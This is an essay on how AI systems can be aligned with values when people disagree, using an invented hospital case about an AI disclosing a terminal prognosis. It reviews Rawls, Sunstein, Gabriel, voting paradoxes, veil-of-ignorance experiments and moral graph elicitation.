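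The remaining option is to let whoever deploys the system decide. *Who Should Decide?* (2024), a chapter in a book on democratic inclusion, partly supports this by arguing that who should have a say depends on the activity and the values behind it, rather than on any general principle. For example, a lecturer should set the exam for a course because this usually produces fair exams, even though the students have more at stake. Similarly, a hospital knows more about triage than an AI company does, and patients know where to complain.

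But the argument doesn't justify letting every deploying body decide however it likes. A welfare office that wants to cut spending may be the institution claimants need protection from. In the invented case, the hospital's purpose of treating the sick is a good reason to reject town A's rule, but a board that depends on A's taxes may accept the rule anyway.

The towns could instead set the triage rule together and leave everything else to the hospital. This fits Miller's advice to choose who decides according to the people and issues a decision covers. But Miller also warns that giving a minority the vote may change nothing. If everyone voted for their own town, B would lose by three to one. Weighting votes by stake wouldn't necessarily help either, because a place in the queue matters as much to a patient from A as to one from B.

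Giving each town a veto would protect town B, but the hospital would need a rule for when the towns can't agree. If that rule favoured town A's residents, A would have no reason to compromise. Ranking patients by medical need alone would be fairer, since it would give neither town an advantage.

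## Handling disagreement among ethical frameworks

Two towns could agree to rank patients by medical need without agreeing on why need should come first. One doctor might support the rule because it saves the most lives, and another because every patient has an equal right to care. Some philosophers hope that rules for AI can work the same way, so that people with different ethical theories can agree on what a system should do without settling which theory is right.

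A harder case from the same invented hospital tests that hope. A 68-year-old woman has glioblastoma, an incurable brain cancer with a median survival of 15 to 20 months under standard treatment. The hospital uses an AI to explain test results and answer patients' questions. Her son asks the staff to stop the AI from telling her the prognosis, because he thinks she would give up if she knew. May the AI withhold the prognosis?

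Physicians interviewed for *Delivering serious news in palliative care and its relationship with moral distress* named withholding information at a family's request as a source of moral conflict more often than any other.

### Four theories and one rule

Consequentialists judge an action by its results. Duty-based ethics holds that people owe each other certain things, such as honesty, even when breaking the duty would have better results. Virtue ethicists ask what a person of good character would do. Relational ethics starts from people's ties to one another, as in Ubuntu, a tradition from sub-Saharan Africa in which people become persons through other people.

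None of these theories gives the son a simple yes or no, but all four could be compatible with a rule requiring the hospital to ask patients beforehand how much they want to know.

| Framework | A reason to tell her | A reason to withhold | Why it could accept asking beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | She can plan her last year | The news may frighten her for months | She probably knows best which would be worse for her |
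| Duty-based | The hospital owes her the truth | She has a right not to know | Nobody lies to her, and she makes the choice |
| Virtue-based | Honesty | Compassion | A tactful question is both honest and kind |
| Relational | A secret can cut her off from her family | Her family may see carrying the news as its responsibility | She can ask her son to receive the news for her |

*Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma* (Fortunato, Scharf and colleagues, 2026) recommends something similar for human doctors. The doctor tells the family that the team respects the family's values but will not lie to the patient, then asks the patient whether she wants to hear the information herself or have relatives hear it instead. The team asks again at important points in her treatment, in case she has changed her mind.

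The agreement holds as long as she can give a clear answer and sticks to it. About half of patients with fast-growing tumours of this type already have a reduced capacity to make medical decisions at diagnosis. If she can't answer, a consequentialist will estimate how the news would affect her, while someone who starts from relationships may leave the decision to her son.

A patient might ask for her son to handle any news about her condition, then type "Am I going to die?" to the AI at two in the morning. Someone who puts honesty first will say that her question cancels the earlier instruction. Her son may think the AI should call him before it answers. A consequentialist would want to know how patients cope when they hear such news alone, from a machine.

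The son could even object to the hospital asking his mother how much she wants to know, because asking reveals that there is something to know. The hospital can avoid this by asking every patient at registration, before any tests. But that wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the family should decide together, regardless of what she prefers.

### Agreeing on a principle, or only on a result

John Rawls gave the best-known account of how people can agree without sharing a moral theory. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) asked how a constitutional democracy could stay stable from one generation to the next. He called a settlement that rests only on each group's interests a modus vivendi, a truce that may end when circumstances change. In an overlapping consensus, each group supports the same political principles from within its own moral outlook, so it has a reason to keep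 them even if it becomes strong enough to abandon them.

Suppose a religious association accepts the hospital's rule only because it can't afford a lawsuit. If its members later win a majority on the hospital's board, they will probably repeal the rule. They are more likely to keep it if their own religion gives them a reason to let dying people know they are dying.

Such reasons can exist even in communities known for keeping bad news from patients. *Mapping potential cultural and religious tensions in end-of-life care for Muslim patients* describes people who would want to know their own prognosis, particularly to prepare for the afterlife, but who hesitate to tell a relative theirs. An overlapping consensus on asking the patient could build on their wish to know, but it would still have to address their hesitation about telling relatives, which the son shares.

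Rawls was writing about principles of justice for a whole society, and principles that general leave a hospital with many options. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein looked for agreement at a more specific level. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) observes that people in legal disputes often agree on a result and a narrow reason for it while disagreeing about the underlying principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. His lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* open with John Stuart Mill's similar remark that people with different ultimate standards often agree on "secondary ends".

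The hospital's ethics committee could therefore draft a procedure without settling whether autonomy matters more than family duty. A nurse would see each adult patient alone, ask who should receive test results, and record the answer where the AI can find it. Members could vote for this procedure while giving four different reasons, or no deep reason.

Sunstein also recognises the reverse case, where people agree on a principle but not on particular cases. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), he describes how people who disagree about what equality requires can still put "equality under the law" into a constitution. Such agreements help people found a state, but they postpone the argument about what the principle requires. The ethics committee would unanimously approve "Respect the patient's dignity", but it would still have to decide what the AI should say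 to her.

Narrow agreements also give an AI little guidance on cases they don't cover. A court can settle one case and leave the next for later, but an AI that talks to every patient has to respond to whatever they type. If a daughter pastes in her mother's pathology report and asks what it means, the hospital's procedure doesn't cover her. To extend the procedure to her, the AI needs some idea of why the hospital adopted it, and the committee reached agreement by leaving the reasons out. The AI could refer unfamiliar cases to a person, which is safer but gives up much of the point of using an AI.

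### Gabriel's case for a fair process

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) applies Rawls's approach to AI, arguing that designers shouldn't try to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. Each of the main Western theories either has implications that seem plainly wrong in some situations or leaves too much undecided. Even someone who found the true theory couldn't expect to convince everyone, because reasonable people disagree about how to live. Building one theory into a powerful technology would impose it on those who reject it.

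Gabriel asks how people who disagree could choose principles fairly. They could look for principles that already have support across cultures, work out what they would choose if they didn't know their own position in society, or deliberate and vote. He thinks these methods can be combined.

Gabriel has since developed the argument with others. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), he and Keeling criticise the idea that an AI should simply be helpful, honest and harmless, because they think it gives too little guidance and doesn't justify the AI's conduct to the people it affects. The son's request shows the first problem, since a helpful AI might do as the family asks, an honest one might tell the patient, and a harmless one might avoid the subject. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that principles from a fair process may vary with the practice and local customs, so a hospital's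 AI could follow different principles from a bank's.

Schuster and Kilov doubt that current methods come close to this ideal. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), they argue that crowdsourcing, training on human ratings and written constitutions all fail when people reasonably disagree. None of these methods gives enough reason to think that a controversial answer is right, or enough political authority to impose it anyway. This is a strong objection to a company that surveys 1,000 people and treats the result as final, but a weaker one to Gabriel, who wants a more inclusive process than any company has run.

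A fair process also leaves practical problems unsolved. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that people can agree on a procedure and still end up with a system that pursues a poor substitute for what they chose, or that nobody has enough information to oversee. The hospital might measure compliance by counting completed forms. Busy nurses could then let relatives fill them in, and the AI would follow the son's wishes while the records showed that his mother had chosen.

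Gabriel's starting point isn't neutral either, because he assumes that people are free and equal. A family that believes the eldest son should speak for his mother may not accept that her view and his count equally. In a later essay on justice and AI, Gabriel goes further and argues that AI in important public roles must support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. These requirements are reasonable, but they come from an egalitarian theory, and requiring a process to meet them rules out some answers before anyone votes.

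### The same opinions, two opposite decisions

People who accept equal votes still have to decide what to vote on. Suppose the hospital will deploy an AI that delivers prognoses only if the tool is both beneficial and fair. It consults three groups of equal size, and everyone within a group agrees:

| Group | Is it beneficial? | Is it fair? | Should the hospital deploy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
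| Nurses | Yes | No | No |
| Families | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

Each group's answers are consistent, but the hospital deploys the tool if it takes a vote on each value and draws the conclusion itself, and doesn't if it asks directly about deployment. Political theorists call this the discursive dilemma. Whoever chooses the ballot question decides the result, without changing anyone's mind or miscounting a vote. Group-aware consensus and the Borda count don't remove that choice, because both start from a ballot that someone has already written.

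A vote on values gives the hospital reasons it can apply to the next tool, but it may commit the hospital to something most voters oppose. A vote on the rule prevents that. However, if a patient asks why the hospital rejected the tool, the hospital can't say the tool was harmful or unfair, because most voters rejected each claim.

AI companies also have to choose whether to ask people about principles or about particular answers. Participants in Anthropic's 2023 project voted on principles, whereas OpenAI's ranked particular answers. A model that follows the most popular principles could give answers that most people dislike. If it gives the most popular answers instead, it may not be following any principle that most people would accept.

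Requiring more than a simple majority helps when there are few values. If more than 75% of people accept each of two values, fewer than 25% reject each one, so fewer than half can reject either, and a majority must accept both. With k values, the threshold that guarantees a majority for the whole set is:

required support for each value = 1 − 1/(2k)

Wide support for each principle in a document doesn't show that most people support the whole document. To guarantee that at least half of participants support every item, average support per item must be at least 90% for five values and about 99.3% for the 75 principles in the public's constitution. If each of the 75 had 85% support, the average participant would not support about 11 of them.

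The hospital could hold both votes and take any conflict between the results back to the three groups. The nurses might explain what they found unfair, and the designers might fix it. The hospital would need to say in advance which vote counts if the conflict remains, so that nobody could choose after seeing the results.

### Choosing without knowing your place

Rawls proposed that people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society, so that they cannot pick the ones that suit them. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) turned this thought experiment into an online game in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*.

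Each participant harvested trees for a cash bonus in a group of four, where some players' fields had many trees and others had few. The participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow. It could collect trees for the most disadvantaged players, or collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping the players with the richest fields. Some participants chose knowing which field they had, while others chose behind the veil, before finding out. The other three players were bots, though only participants in the fourth study knew this.

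An odds ratio above 1 means that people behind the veil were more likely to help the worst-off:

| Study | What was distinctive | Participants | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 239 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Participants harvested in a real-time game | 891 | 2.2 |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 |
| 5 | Labels said only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | 235 | No clear effect |

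If half of the people who knew their field chose to help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% did so behind the veil.

After the harvest, the researchers gave participants a new position and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off now had a rich field and would have gained by switching. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of the others. The veil had no such effect on people who had chosen to maximise the harvest and now had a poor field. Of those who had chosen behind the veil, 29% kept their principle, compared with 33% of those who had not.

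Participants who mentioned fairness when explaining their choice were much more likely to have helped the worst-off. In the first study, mentioning fairness predicted choices behind the veil far better than attitudes to risk or political views did. But participants gave their explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for another reason.

The fifth study gives reason for caution about using the method. Participants saw charts of who would get what, but no description in words, and the veil had no clear effect on what they chose, although those behind it still mentioned fairness more often than the others. The study was small, so it could have missed a modest effect. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that moral reasoning may be less likely to affect people's choices when the principles aren't described in words. If so, whoever writes the descriptions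 has a good deal of influence over those choices.

The experiments had other limits. Participants could choose between only two principles, although earlier research had found support for mixtures that guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximise the total. They all lived in the UK and could win at most £1.50 from the harvest, and their second choice was hypothetical.

More importantly for disagreement between ethical theories, the game hid only participants' fields from them. Rawls's veil also hides people's moral beliefs, which no experiment can do. The game shows that people can be less self-interested when they don't know their position, but a convinced consequentialist would still be one behind its veil. Even people who accept Rawls's thought experiment disagree about its result. Rawls expected people to protect the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi expected them to maximise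 the overall return.

The veil of ignorance might still help the hospital, because the son's disagreement with his mother comes partly from his position. The hospital could ask people to choose a rule without knowing whether they would be the patient or the patient's child. Someone who would want to know their own prognosis but wouldn't tell a parent theirs would then find that these two views conflict. People who would rather leave bad news to their families even as patients would keep their view, and the rule would have to accommodate them.

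### Asking which value is wiser

Moral Graph Elicitation is meant to reconcile people's values instead of counting them. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tested it on 500 Americans who matched the population by age, sex and politics. OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme supported the work.

Participants chose one of three deliberately divisive requests to a chatbot. A Christian girl asks for advice because she is considering an abortion, a parent wants to make a 10-year-old do his homework, or a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The procedure then had three stages:

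1. GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should consider. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to. It recorded the answers on a "values card".
2. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Participants judged whether the person in each story had become wiser.
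3. The researchers linked two values when a majority agreed that one was wiser in a given context. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method first used for web pages, in which a value gains more from beating one that has itself beaten others.

The resulting map, or moral graph, had 85 values and 100 links. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly, even when others had judged a different one wiser. Three-quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants. Participants took a median of 15 minutes.

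On abortion, women with relevant experience most often expressed the value "informed autonomy". It rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. This result is attractive to anyone who wants to recognise experience without choosing experts beforehand, but it covers only one value on one question.

The method probably finds so much agreement partly because it asks how a chatbot should advise the girl rather than whether abortion is right. A participant who opposes abortion and one who supports the right to it can both want the chatbot to help her find someone wise to talk to. Much as Sunstein would expect, they agree about how to advise her and may disagree about abortion as much as before.

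The method proposed by Klingefjord and colleagues isn't neutral between ethical theories. They take their idea of a value from the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang, and treat moral growth as a series of gains in wisdom with no ultimate rule behind them, which suits virtue ethics. Someone who believes in an absolute duty never to take innocent life may not see that duty as a slogan with a deeper value underneath, or think that balancing it against other concerns is wiser.

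Another weakness is that GPT-4 helped write the cards and wrote the stories that presented each change as a plausible improvement. Participants may have been responding to how well the stories were written, a risk the researchers acknowledge. They could test this by giving other participants stories in which people move in the opposite direction. If readers found those changes wise too, the links would depend more on GPT-4's writing than on the values.

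About 4% of the time, the process couldn't reconcile a conflict and made no recommendation. The researchers also expected it to fail where one side can gain only at the other's expense. They had not yet trained a model on the graph, and they didn't know whether the method would work as well in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria or China.

### Agreement on a bad rule

A fair process has no built-in protection against a mistake that all its participants share, so they could all agree on a rule and still be wrong. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since people in the past accepted serious injustices that almost everyone now condemns.

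Many oncologists avoid discussing prognosis because they fear it will destroy a patient's hope, and the son has the same worry. Fortunato and colleagues cite a study of 672 patients with advanced cancer whose hopefulness had risen slightly three months after they discussed the end of life and planned their care. The study suggests that the fear is often exaggerated, though it can't show that the conversations raised patients' hopes, because patients who have them may be readier for them.

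This disagreement was partly about facts, and better evidence can change people's minds about those. Defenders of local agreement can therefore reply that rules should be open to revision. The hospital could review its rule every year and ask patients how they felt after hearing the news or choosing not to. But evidence about hope won't persuade someone who thinks the hospital owes her the truth even if it makes her miserable.

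Gabriel rejects a relativist view that a rule is right for a community if the community accepts it, because this would let whoever governs a territory decide how AI treats everyone there. Laukkonen and colleagues note that Chinese law requires generative AI to follow "core socialist values" set by the Communist Party. The requirement shows which values the government wants AI to follow, but not that those values are right, or even that most Chinese people agree with them.

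### The patient who disagrees with her own community

Local agreement can also hide the views of the people with the most at stake. In China, families often ask doctors to keep a terminal diagnosis from the patient. Yet research cited in *Chinese medical teachers’ cultural attitudes influence palliative care education* found that patients favour disclosure more often than their families or doctors do. A developer who asked only families and doctors about "Chinese values" could build an AI that withholds the diagnosis from many Chinese patients who want to know it.

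Concealment can be hard on the families too. Relatives in *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients* described growing anxiety as the cancer progressed and they had to find plausible explanations for new treatments. An AI that answers the patient's questions every day would have to invent many more explanations.

A default based on a community's custom would fail every patient who doesn't follow that custom, just as a national default would fail some grieving chatbot users. Asking each patient would avoid most of these failures. But a woman asked in front of her son might say what he wants to hear, so the hospital would need to ask her privately and let her change her answer without telling him.

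Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Envisioning Communities*, offer a more general protection. They want communities to define what counts as a social good, but require a project to increase each member's capabilities, meaning the real opportunities people have to live in ways they have reason to value. They reject any method that adds up benefits and lets a large gain for the majority outweigh a minority's losses. For the patient, such opportunities might include the chance to settle her affairs while she still can. Someone still has to decide which opportunities count, and a community that leaves this to its elders may omit the one she most needs.

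### Vague agreement and no agreement

People agree most easily on terms that they can each interpret differently. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. The review also found that the documents differed on what these principles meant and how to apply them. Many of the documents came from companies, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America. A shared vocabulary among this limited group of organisations falls well short of an overlapping consensus.

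One remedy is to test a principle on cases before counting it as agreed. If committee members all endorse "honesty" but disagree about the message at two in the morning, they haven't yet agreed on what honesty requires of the AI.

Waiting for agreement also has a drawback, because it keeps the current practice in place. In a 2012 survey of patients with advanced lung or bowel cancer, doctors first raised prognosis roughly a month before death. If the hospital's committee needed everyone's consent to change such a practice, one doctor could block the change indefinitely. The hospital could instead adopt the new rule for a fixed trial period, after which members who wanted to keep it would have to defend it with evidence.

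### Whether human rights can be the floor

Many people would answer these objections by setting out some rights that no local agreement could override. Gabriel finds this promising because supporters of human rights justify them in different ways, and writers have found grounds for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But he also sees a trade-off. Rights not to be harmed have wide support but leave many questions open, while rights to goods such as health care give designers more guidance but have less support.

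The floor is therefore a contested framework too. Laukkonen and colleagues list values that recur across many cultures, including physical safety and the ability to make one's own choices, but acknowledge that some traditions rank these below collective stability or authority. Fortunato and colleagues hold that every patient has a legal and ethical right to information about her condition. A family that sees medical news as belonging to all its members could object that this right assumes the individualism in dispute.

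The best reply is that a patient can give up a right to information. A woman who trusts her son can let him handle the matter and live by her family's values, but a rule that always puts the family first doesn't accommodate a woman who wants to know. The right allows more ways of living, which is a good reason to prefer it. Because it still makes delegation the patient's choice, a hospital that adopts it should admit that it has taken a side.

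### Resolving disagreement or making it workable

Some value conflicts are illusory, such as those that rest on a factual mistake or on two people having different situations in mind. Supporters of community-grounded methods sometimes go further and suggest that disagreement dissolves once people stop debating theory and look together at a real case. Klingefjord and colleagues come close to this when they say that value conflicts are often illusory. But their participants typically spent only about 15 minutes on the whole process, including the interview, and didn't have to live under the result, so the study can't show that deeper conflicts had disappeared.

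There is much better support for the weaker claim that grounding a rule in a particular practice can let people act together despite their disagreements, and can show them which cases still divide them. Members of the ethics committee can accept a private question at registration without changing their ethical theories.

Suppose 200 families a year ask the hospital to conceal a prognosis. In 150 of these cases, the patient has given a clear and consistent answer, so the AI can follow her wishes. In another 30 she can no longer answer, and in 20 she has contradicted herself. The rule settles three-quarters of the disputes, but the ethics committee still has to debate whether honesty matters more than protecting the patient in the other 50.
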